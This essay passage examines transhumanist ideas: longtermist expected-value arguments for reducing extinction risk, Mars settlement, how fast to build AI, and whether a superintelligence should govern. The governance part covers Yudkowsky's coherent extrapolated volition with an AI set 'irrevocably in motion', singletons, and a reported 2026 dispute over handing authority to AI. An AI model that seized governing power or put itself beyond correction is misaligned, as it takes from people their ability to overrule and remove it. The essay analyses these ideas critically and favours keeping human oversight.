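If digital minds are not conscious, replacing people with them would be a catastrophe even if it happened peacefully. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Bostrom imagined "an uninhabited society", with structures far more intricate and intelligent than any today but without any being whose welfare mattered. Uploads might still say they were happy, and machines might still compose music and pass laws. Some human aims could survive, because a machine that felt nothing could still protect a forest. But pleasure and love need somebody to feel them, so they would be lost no matter how many digital minds there were.

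Some enthusiasts expect that AI will eventually give each person a private simulated world, with simulated companions who want whatever that person wants. Two influential theories of thought imply that someone who lived entirely in such a world might end up with no thoughts at all, even if their brain stayed healthy.

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to have beliefs is to take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. If Anna says a shirt is green, she is no longer entitled to say it is red, and other people can hold her to this. Nobody would hold her to it in a world where everyone always gave way to her. John McDowell holds that thoughts get their content from perceiving a real environment and acting in it, as a frog does when it catches flies and avoids predators. A world that rearranged itself to suit every wish would be more like a dream than an environment. On either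 theory, Anna would not be deceived or unhappy in such a world, because she would no longer have the beliefs and desires needed to be either.

The argument applies only to total immersion. McDowell allows that memories might sustain some thought in a brain that once had a body, and Anna could say that her simulated world was a real environment. Many philosophers also reject both theories. But if either is right, the first link in the chain fails, because a mind would need more than a pattern of processing in a brain. It would also need a world that could resist it, or other people who could disagree with it. An AI or an upload that worked and argued with others might still have a mind, while a perfect copy of Anna's brain in a private paradise might not.

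Nobody can yet test whether a digital mind has experiences, so people could be wrong in either direction. If machines replaced people because everyone wrongly believed the machines were conscious, nobody would be left to discover the error. Treating conscious machines as objects could also be a terrible wrong, but the people living alongside them could still discover the mistake and stop.

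## Whether vast possible futures should guide present choices

Digital minds also interest transhumanists because there could be enormous numbers of them. Early transhumanists mostly described posthuman life as good for whoever got to live it. Bostrom began to estimate how many beings that might be, which turned the hope into an argument about priorities. If the future could hold far more good lives than the present does, slightly raising the chance of such a future may do more good than a large, certain benefit to people alive now.

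Derek Parfit made the central comparison in 1984, in a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the greatest difference was between the two wars, because the few survivors of the first could rebuild, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war.

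### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives are lost if humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would support 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10^13 possible lives. The loss is much larger if the people are digital. Bostrom cited an estimate that machines built around a star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and assumed that running a human mind takes 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at once, so delay would mean the loss of about 10^38 possible lives per century, or about 10^29 per second.

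Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1 per cent of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. For a utilitarian who wants to maximise well-being, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over ten million years. Writers now mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for futures that fail or go wrong, not for futures that arrive late, according to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good.

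By 2013 Bostrom had proposed a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepted that there are other moral aims.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never gains nearly as much control over nature as it could have. He adds that losing forever the chance to transform human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. A bioconservative could share his horror of extinction and still regard the loss of that chance as a success. The rule therefore reflects a transhumanist view of a good future as well as a concern for survival.

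### Bostrom's sum

The best-known calculation in the 2013 paper leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

1. Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time.
2. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.
3. Somebody lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8, or one in a hundred million.
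4. The expected gain, meaning the gain multiplied by its probability, is 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives.

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or pay for this small reduction in risk. The reduction has a hundred times the expected value, although it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

With space settlement and digital minds included, Bostrom's estimate of the number of future lives rises to 10^52. He gives this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and still finds that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives. His inputs give 10^30, so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. A weakness of calculations on this scale is that even an error that large leaves the conclusion unchanged, so readers have little reason to notice it.

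### What the sum assumes

Bostrom assumes that value is additive, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, whenever they occur and whether or not the people exist yet. Reducing the risk of everyone dying by 10^-8 saves, on average, about 80 of the eight billion people now alive. Nearly all the rest of the hundred million are people who will never be born if humanity dies out. Someone who thinks we wrong nobody by failing to create them can count the 80 and ignore the rest. Bostrom argued in 2003 that his conclusion requires only that a significant part of value be additive. This makes it acceptable to more people, but it does not answer someone who gives possible people no weight.

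The argument also depends on how large the future is likely to be, not just how large it could be. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that longtermists ask how many people a planet could support when they should ask how many will probably live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, and fertility in most rich countries has been below replacement for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the world average settled at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people would ever be born. Bostrom's calculation would then yield at most 300 lives. The projection is a useful corrective, but extrapolating a fertility rate over many centuries is as risky as extrapolating Moore's law.

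Thorstad points out that people could program digital minds to value expansion, so these minds might escape this limit. But their lives would count fully only if they were conscious persons, and nobody has shown that they would be. The largest totals therefore depend on one of the most doubtful premises.

Finally, the calculation relies on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Multiplying gains by probabilities works well for an insurer, because average losses across thousands of similar houses are predictable. Humanity will go extinct only once, so no such average exists, and nobody can tell whether a grant to a research institute lowers the risk by 10^-8, lowers it by 10^-12 or slightly raises it. Philosophers call the willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one "fanaticism". Bostrom observes that a risk can be serious even if nobody can quantify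 it, just as a cave is unsafe to enter while nobody knows whether a hungry lion is inside. That is a good reason to worry about extinction, but it does not justify relying on precise estimates of tiny changes in the risk.

### If every century stays dangerous

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad accepts additive value and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument. He then asks what happens if the danger never goes away. Suppose a century of human life has value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. Adding up all the centuries, each weighted by the chance that humanity survives it, gives an expected future worth

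v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent in every century, close to what many longtermists estimate for this one, the expected future is worth only four centuries, however long Earth stays habitable. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the expected future is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The gain is fv. For example, a cut of one tenth lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. Surviving this century is worth five centuries, the present one and the four expected after it, so lowering the risk by 2 percentage points gains 2 per cent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk altogether would add only v, because later centuries would still be just as dangerous.

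This result does not depend on r, so halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth no more than halving one of 2 per cent. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. In Thorstad's model, a higher risk of extinction therefore weakens the case for putting its prevention above everything else, although people who make that case often stress how likely extinction is.

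The next table applies his formulas to Bostrom's future on Earth, with a billion people in each century who live for a hundred years.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected gain from cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 50 lives |
| 1% for ever | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% for ever | 10,000 lives |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | about 80,000 lives |
| 20% for two centuries, then none for the rest of a billion years | about 80 million lives |

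Bostrom's figure of a hundred million is close to the bottom row. His calculation assumes that reducing risk gives humanity a chance of surviving the whole billion years. But to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million per century, which is about a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent.

Thorstad shows how this could affect real spending. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent would save years of life for between 12.5 cents and $5 each, on the most favourable of their three models. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 per cent per century and counts only the effect on this century's risk, the cost of the biological spending rises to between $250 and $1,000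 per year of life. If the total risk is 1 per cent, the cost is no more than $50, which is again better than the charities.

In Thorstad's model, cutting a 20 per cent risk to 18 gains a tenth of v, the value of one century. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 billion years of life, which is far from astronomical but still a strong reason to reduce the risk. The model does not, however, support the claim that a minute reduction outweighs almost everything else.

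Growth in the value of each century raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If humanity spread outwards in all directions at a steady speed, the space it occupied would grow with the cube of time. If the value of each century grew in the same way and the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 present centuries. That is a great deal, but far less than 10^52 lives.

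### When the danger might end

Some longtermists reply that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk is high because people have gained dangerous powers faster than the wisdom to use them, and it will fall sharply once they gain that wisdom. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical sum if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. He compares someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

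Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united, but says little about how this would reduce the risk many times over. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, they value extra consumption less and spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the main risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence in control of Earth.

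These reasons for doubt may not be enough. If someone gives the bottom row of the table a 1 per cent chance of being true and the top row 99 per cent, the expected gain is still about 800,000 lives, or 16,000 times the gain under permanent danger. To keep the expected gain small, Thorstad has to show that a long safe future is extremely improbable or refuse to take small probabilities at face value. He had hoped to make his case without questioning expected-value reasoning, but it seems to need one of these steps.

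He also leaves aside the argument that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. For that to work, the AI would have to arrive within a century or two, and people would have to survive its arrival, which many longtermists consider the greatest danger they face. It would have to prevent wars, engineered plagues and hostile AIs so reliably that the risk became tiny. A fall from 20 to 1 per cent would not be enough, because cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth less than two centuries. The AI and its successors would also have to keep good goals for longer than any human institution has lasted. Recent progress makes an early arrival more plausible, but it is almost no evidence about whether a machine's goals would stay good for a million years.

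### Becker and Ćirković on space

The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, attacks these visions in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). In *Um, Yeah, We're Not Colonizing Mars*, Becker reports that Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050, in a colony that could survive if the supply rockets stopped. He considers this hopeless because, as he says in The Nerd Reich's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, Mars has too little gravity, too much radiation, no breathable air and poisonous soil. *We're Not Going to Colonize Mars*, by biblioracle, draws on the book and adds that settlers would have to live mostly underground and that pregnant women would need a centrifuge to imitate Earth's gravity.

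Becker argues that Earth would be safer than the Mars base Musk wants, even if an asteroid like the one that killed most dinosaurs were on its way. In a passage Ćirković quotes, Becker accepts that the impact would probably kill everybody on Earth, but says that settlers on Mars would be certain to die once supplies from home stopped. Ćirković answers that this treats an early plan as if nobody could ever improve it. By the same reasoning, a Sumerian who knew only stone wheels might have concluded that lands without the right stone could never have carts. Ćirković expects any colony to need supplies at first but almost certainly to become independent later, so starting sooner would end the dependence sooner.

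Becker and Ćirković are partly talking about different centuries. Becker has the better case about 2050, while Ćirković is right that the limits of a first base do not determine what people could build in 500 years. But starting sooner brings independence sooner only if independence is possible, and Ćirković's "almost certainly" needs evidence about farming, manufacturing and childbirth on Mars that nobody has.

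Becker's physical objections also don't apply to much of the longtermist argument. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives includes only lives on Earth, and the larger totals consist mainly of digital minds, which don't need air or normal gravity.

Becker also objects on political grounds. Publishers Weekly reports his view that longtermism gives profitable technology ventures an unearned "moral veneer", and that talk of space colonies distracts people from cutting carbon emissions. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, describes a talk in which Becker showed Amazon founder Jeff Bezos warning that people who stayed on Earth would have to cap their population and energy use, and offering space as the solution. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly argues that investors can present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty by claiming to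 protect humanity's future.

Ćirković replies that no future, including one Becker would like, is possible unless people manage extinction risks. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding rules against it, and by saying that people will never leave Earth while warning that space settlement will drain resources. The charge about space fails because a hopeless project can still waste a great deal of money. The charge about AI is stronger if the rules are meant only to prevent superintelligence, but companies can still harm people while pursuing an impossible goal.

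He is right that every future depends on avoiding extinction, but this proves less than he wants. Someone who cares only about the people now alive already has a strong reason to avoid extinction, so Becker could work to prevent nuclear war and still reject Bostrom's calculation. It does not follow that possible people in the far future should outweigh the poor and the sick today, or that technology executives should decide how to protect them.

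Evidence could settle parts of this dispute, such as whether children can grow up healthy on Mars or whether anyone can build a superintelligence. Becker's doubts about superintelligence have become harder to defend, since AI systems now do research that sceptics long thought beyond them. But no experiment will show whether a world with trillions of people is better than a stable one with a few billion, or how much inequality people should accept for the sake of growth. Becker thinks humanity's greatest problems are social ones that more energy and intelligence are unlikely to solve. Ćirković replies, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin, that technology includes every active human way of dealing with the material world, but this broader definition doesn't help anyone choose between funding a rocket and funding a hospital.

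### Speed or caution in building AI

Small changes in the inputs to this calculation can reverse the conclusion about AI. Someone who counts all future lives equally and expects a safe future of a billion years should be extremely cautious. A year's delay would lose only a billionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion.

But other dangers continue while developers wait. Suppose war and disease carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger. A year's delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset that risk. If safety research achieves less, concern for future generations favours going ahead. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be a rational gamble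 for humanity, though it calls any such estimate very speculative.

The risk from AI is itself disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that although power would help a machine achieve many goals, it does not follow that the machine would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. This exposes a gap in the argument that AI will seek power. His evidence that machines will have similar scruples is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but it does not show how a far more capable system would act.

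People who care only about those now alive have more reason to hurry, as Bostrom noted in 2003, because they may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out an example. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

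(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If medicine could extend the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is the level of risk below which average life expectancy would rise, not the risk people ought to accept. The average can rise even when the bargain is a bad one, such as giving up 40 fairly secure years for a 3 per cent chance of a very long life. Many people would refuse, just as many would refuse to give up a million certain lives for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a vast future. In Bostrom's later models, developers can wait while safety improves, and in most of these models the best delay is a few years at most. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. For many of the models' settings, he recommends reaching a high level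 of capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Replying to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom says he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, all things considered. He had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of all future lives, but left that for later work. In 2003 he would have accepted a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. *Optimal Timing*, published in 2026, seldom recommends waiting even ten years, mainly because it considers only people alive today.

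The two ways of counting disagree much less about short delays. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day. Amodei proposed a wait of up to 90 days. If that wait delayed a superintelligence by the full 90 days, and the superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, about 15 million more people would die, or 0.2 per cent of humanity. Even someone who counts only the living should accept the wait if the extra testing lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points.

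## Whether a wiser intelligence should govern

An AI that kept wars, engineered plagues and hostile machines in check for a million years, as some longtermists hope, would need more power than any government has ever had. Transhumanists disagree about whether people should give a machine that power, and Hughes lists this disagreement as the third of his seven contradictions. Most transhumanists believe firmly in civil liberties, but many doubt that ordinary people can tell what is good for them and expect much better minds to exist one day. If the best judge should decide, it seems people should let those minds govern.

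Most of the dispute is about whether better judgment gives an intelligence the right to govern. Evidence of human bias shows that people judge badly, but not who is entitled to decide. A surgeon usually knows more about a patient's illness than the patient does, and still needs the patient's consent to operate.

The argument over whether a wiser intelligence should govern is older than computers. John Stuart Mill thought free people generally pursue their own interests better than anyone else could for them, but many Enlightenment thinkers had put their hopes in capable monarchs. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than two hundred rats of his own species. It also seemed easier to convert one ruler to reason than a whole nation, and rulers such as Joseph II of Austria, who abolished serfdom, seemed to confirm this. In H. G. Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a technocratic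 "Dictatorship of the Air" takes over after a world war. It stamps out religion and promotes science for a hundred years, until people overthrow it and the state withers away.

Hughes finds the same impatience in Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that raising a hundred million dollars was "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change. Yudkowsky's claim was about what is practical, not who should rule. Another of Hughes's examples, the transhumanist Michael Anissimov, did defend machine rule. He argued that power corrupts people because they evolved to reward allies and punish enemies, whereas engineers could build an AI without selfish motives. Engineers may be able to do that, but today's leading systems learn from human writing, and intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

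### The surveys of transhumanists

In 2005 and 2007 the World Transhumanist Association asked its members whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best existing political systems, even if people might devise better ones in future. Hughes reports that a third of respondents did not agree that they were.

His essay gives the share but not the number of respondents. Hughes (2007) reports elsewhere that more than 1,100 members answered the 2004 and 2005 surveys together, so the 2005 result comes from only some of those replies. Chance is probably a minor problem, since even with 400 respondents it would rarely move a result of one third by more than five percentage points. It matters more that the respondents were members who chose to reply. Reynolds (2008) noted in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that 90 per cent of respondents to the association's third survey, published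 that January, were men.

The question also doesn't measure how many members wanted a wiser ruler. Max More had written that democratic arrangements have no value in themselves, and the investor Peter Thiel hoped to escape politics altogether through the sea, outer space or cyberspace. Both might have declined to praise democracy, yet Hughes says that neither ever advocated enlightened despotism. Someone who was unsure, or who preferred direct votes to parties, might also have declined. The surveys show that support for liberal democracy was far from unanimous among organised transhumanists twenty years ago, but they don't measure support for rule by AI, then or now.

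### A world with one government

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. He argued that humanity needs some form of global government to deal with dangers such as nuclear war and bioterrorism. A singleton could also stop competition that leads to outcomes nobody wants. For example, if one country engineered its workers to suit a harsher kind of capitalism, its rivals might feel forced to do the same, but a singleton could forbid the practice everywhere.

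Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than a machine or a tyranny. Its voters could dismiss their leaders every few years without threatening the republic itself. Today, critics of a bad government can flee abroad, its subjects can see that other countries do better, and some tyrannies have fallen because they lost a war. None of this could happen under a singleton, even a democratic one, so its own institutions would have to correct every serious mistake.

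### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to describe a goal for a superintelligence that would not make its programmers the rulers of the world. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act, in a similar way, on the volition of humanity as a whole.

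1. The AI models the people alive at the time, in as much detail as it needs. The programmers count for no more than anyone else.
2. It estimates what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to outgrow his hatred and would then be horrified at the idea, the AI does not count the killing as Fred's volition.
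3. It also estimates how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".
4. It looks for wishes that these extrapolated people share. It takes into account how uncertain its predictions are, how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
5. Where the wishes agree strongly enough, it acts on them. One of its first acts might be to replace itself with something people would prefer, such as a constitution or a legislative procedure.

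Extrapolated wishes may still conflict, and the AI would not settle this by a simple majority. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes did not converge, the AI would leave the choice open, and if they were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would shut down. Within two days of writing these rules, however, Yudkowsky worried that a constant need for compromise would make it too hard to correct the programmers' starting point, and suggested that most of the rules belonged to a later stage.

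### A vote on a dam

Suppose a town of 100 voters must decide whether to build a dam. Marta votes for it because she expects it to stop the floods, but a survey she has not read shows that it would put her own street under water. The dam wins by 60 votes to 40. If 35 of the 60, including Marta, made this mistake, an AI that correctly extrapolated the voters' wishes would find 25 people for the dam and 75 against. Marta would agree with the extrapolation as soon as she saw the survey, even though it contradicts her vote.

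Suppose the AI also predicts that after fifty years of study Marta would want everyone to leave the valley to the wolves. Present-day Marta finds this appalling. Yudkowsky would give such a remote wish much less weight, and would trust it more as a reason not to act than as a reason to act.

The town then considers a road. Sixty voters mildly want it, ten desperately want to save the wood in its path, and thirty do not care. If a mild wish counts as 1 and a desperate one as 7, saving the wood scores 70 and the road 60. If a desperate wish counts as 5, saving the wood scores only 50. The choice of scale reverses the ranking, and Yudkowsky offers no formula for comparing the strength of different people's wishes. He was writing about humanity's basic rules rather than roads, but an AI would need such a scale for those too.

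The dam example also shows that overruling people may achieve little. Somebody could have shown Marta the survey and let the town vote again. Overruling her achieves more than explaining only if there is no time to explain, or if she would hear the explanation and reject it. In the second case, neither she nor her neighbours can tell a correct extrapolation from a mistaken one.

Yudkowsky accepts this where people deal with one another. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. He makes an exception for superintelligence, since a machine that granted a foolish wish to the letter could kill the person who made the wish. He thought humanity needed "emergency first aid", and there is a case for acting without consent in an emergency, but people usually expect to get their say back when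 it is over.

### False consciousness and the off switch

In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (2018), Hughes compares coherent extrapolated volition to Marxism-Leninism. Marxists call workers' mistaken ideas about their own interests "false consciousness", and Leninists claimed that the Party understood those interests better than the workers did. Hughes calls the proposal the Silicon Valley version of the same idea. As evidence, he quotes Yudkowsky's reply to someone who asked what would happen if a person disagreed with the result: "Imagine the silliness of arguing with your own extrapolated volition."

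The quotation stops too early, because in the next paragraph Yudkowsky writes that the extrapolation "has no moral authority" and that he would not be under the slightest obligation to change his mind to match it. He says he needs to make his own decisions so that he can one day "grow up and vote". He expected direct voting to take over gradually, as people's decisions came closer to what they would want on reflection. A Leninist party also had its own doctrine and interests, while Yudkowsky refused to let the programmers write in even a bill of rights. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

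Part of the comparison still holds after these corrections. In both cases, somebody acts in people's name based on wishes those people do not have, and may continue despite their protests. Leaving out a bill of rights is also a risk. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he calls this "a real possibility".

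His main safeguard against such results is an off switch. Before the AI started work for good, the programmers could abandon the project, or let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could not adjust the outcome to their taste, because Yudkowsky thought that would amount to taking over the world. He also saw that the judge might reject a good outcome. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been horrified by some of its moral progress, and might have said no to all of it. He thought the AI must eventually be "set irrevocably in motion". After that, people could influence events only through the process itself, so its first version would have to be good enough to notice and repair its own faults.

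Yudkowsky has since become much more cautious about using the plan. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a plan for a very advanced AI, to be used only if the builders are extremely confident that they can give the AI complicated goals. He does not think anyone is close to that, and he and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book. Hughes's 2010 portrait of Yudkowsky as wanting to hasten the day when a machine takes charge therefore no longer fits him. But a halt would only postpone the handover, and would not settle whether it could ever be right.

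### Hughes's own defence of democracy

Hughes wanted transhumanists to seek a better world through liberal democracy. He argued that enhancement, helpful AI and electronic communication would enable citizens to understand and pursue their interests, which would strengthen democracy. But he ended his essay by admitting that he too would be tempted by an enlightened despot, even a machine like HAL from *2001*, if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward.

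Rubin used this admission against Hughes in The New Atlantis, arguing that Hughes values democracy as a means to a posthuman future and so has little answer to anyone who offers a faster means. He quoted Alexis de Tocqueville's nineteenth-century warning of a mild and far-sighted power that would provide for people's needs and pleasures while keeping them "fixed irrevocably in childhood", and suspected that many transhumanists would welcome such a power. One reader accused Rubin of quoting selectively, since Hughes had plainly called on transhumanists to defend self-government. The reader had a point, because the admission is conditional and Hughes did not believe the condition was met. But Rubin is right that a defence of democracy based only on its results fails if the results change.

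Rubin also corrects Hughes's history. He says liberal writers praised reforming monarchs because monarchs had the power to reform, and the reforms then made despotic rule harder. A superintelligence would be designed to rule permanently and need not die, whereas Joseph II died in 1790 and many of his reforms did not outlast him.

*The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (Carrico, 2008) defends democracy without appealing to its results. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician and persistent critic of the movement, holds that democracy means giving people a voice in the public decisions that concern them. On this view, democracy is not a method for reaching an ideal order that somebody already knows, so no one can improve on it just by reaching that order sooner. Carrico also charged that transhumanists' talk of existential risk supplies excuses for bypassing democratic politics. A commenter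 reasonably asked him to name people who had advocated this. The danger is still real, since governments have often used emergencies to justify taking powers.

By 2018 Hughes had expanded his answer, arguing that all governments already run partly on algorithms, such as tax rules and benefits formulas, and that computers can apply them more cheaply and often more fairly. He conceded that computers can also repeat old injustices, as when courts use software trained on the records of a racist society to recommend bail or parole. His remedy was to strengthen citizens. They would use software to debate, organise, and watch officials and companies, as Kenyans had used the Ushahidi app to report election fraud. Eventually they would connect their brains to machines to keep up.

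This is better than Hughes's earlier defence because it includes a way for people to hold the machines to account, but the last part of the remedy does not yet exist. Until it does, citizens would have to check the government's AI with AI of their own, which helps only if the two do not share faults or an owner. Hughes also calls the replacement of human government by algorithms "desirable and inevitable". If it is inevitable, citizens can influence how it happens but cannot refuse it.

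### The argument of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that a similar disagreement had begun among the leading AI companies. Mills (2026) wrote in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's discussions, and "some employees" could mean a dozen people or several hundred.

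Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he mentioned a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to people. Both remarks are milder in context. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and he presented the economy as one of several ideas, all with "tons of possible problems". A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

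Amodei responded the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to be safer or more efficient. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI carrying out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

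Amodei's rivals had already taken the popular position that AI should not govern. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei replied that rival executives were repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. All three men sell competing products, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so each had a commercial reason to sound reassuring. Their stated positions on whether AI should govern are the same, and they disagree mostly about who is sincere.

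Some people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company says that rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome but is much better than everyone dying. These anecdotes suggest that fatalism may be spreading the idea as much as enthusiasm is. Torres (2026) complains in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that the companies are deploying dangerous technology without the public's consent, and neither attitude, nor a debate among executives, provides that consent.

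### Who can still say no

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful but too simple. Suppose a country uses an AI to help set its interest rates. If the AI recommends a rate and a committee votes on it, the country is taking advice. If the AI sets the rate but parliament can overrule or replace it, the country has delegated a task. If nobody can overrule or remove the AI, the country has given up power, even if the AI controls only interest rates.

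People who delegate decisions to a machine may be able to end the arrangement without being able to reverse everything it has done. Regulators can take self-driving cars off the road, for example, but the passenger cannot undo a crash. This matters most when the results are deadly, as with fully autonomous weapons, because a government could withdraw the weapons but the deaths they had caused would be permanent. Amodei told CBS in February that democracies might eventually need such weapons if their enemies deployed them first.

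A country can also lose control of what it delegates without anybody choosing that outcome. After thirty years of good interest rates, the committee might have disbanded and nobody at the central bank might know how to set rates. Parliament would keep its legal power to switch off the AI but would not dare to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. Anthropic said that Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of its code in September. Its engineers can reject any of that code but would find it increasingly hard to do without Claude. Advice can become binding in practice in the same way, because an official who ignores a recommendation and turns out to be wrong may lose their job, while one who follows it can blame the machine. To remain able to take back control, a country would have to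 practise doing so, for instance by having people set the rates for one month a year.

### If the machine really judged better

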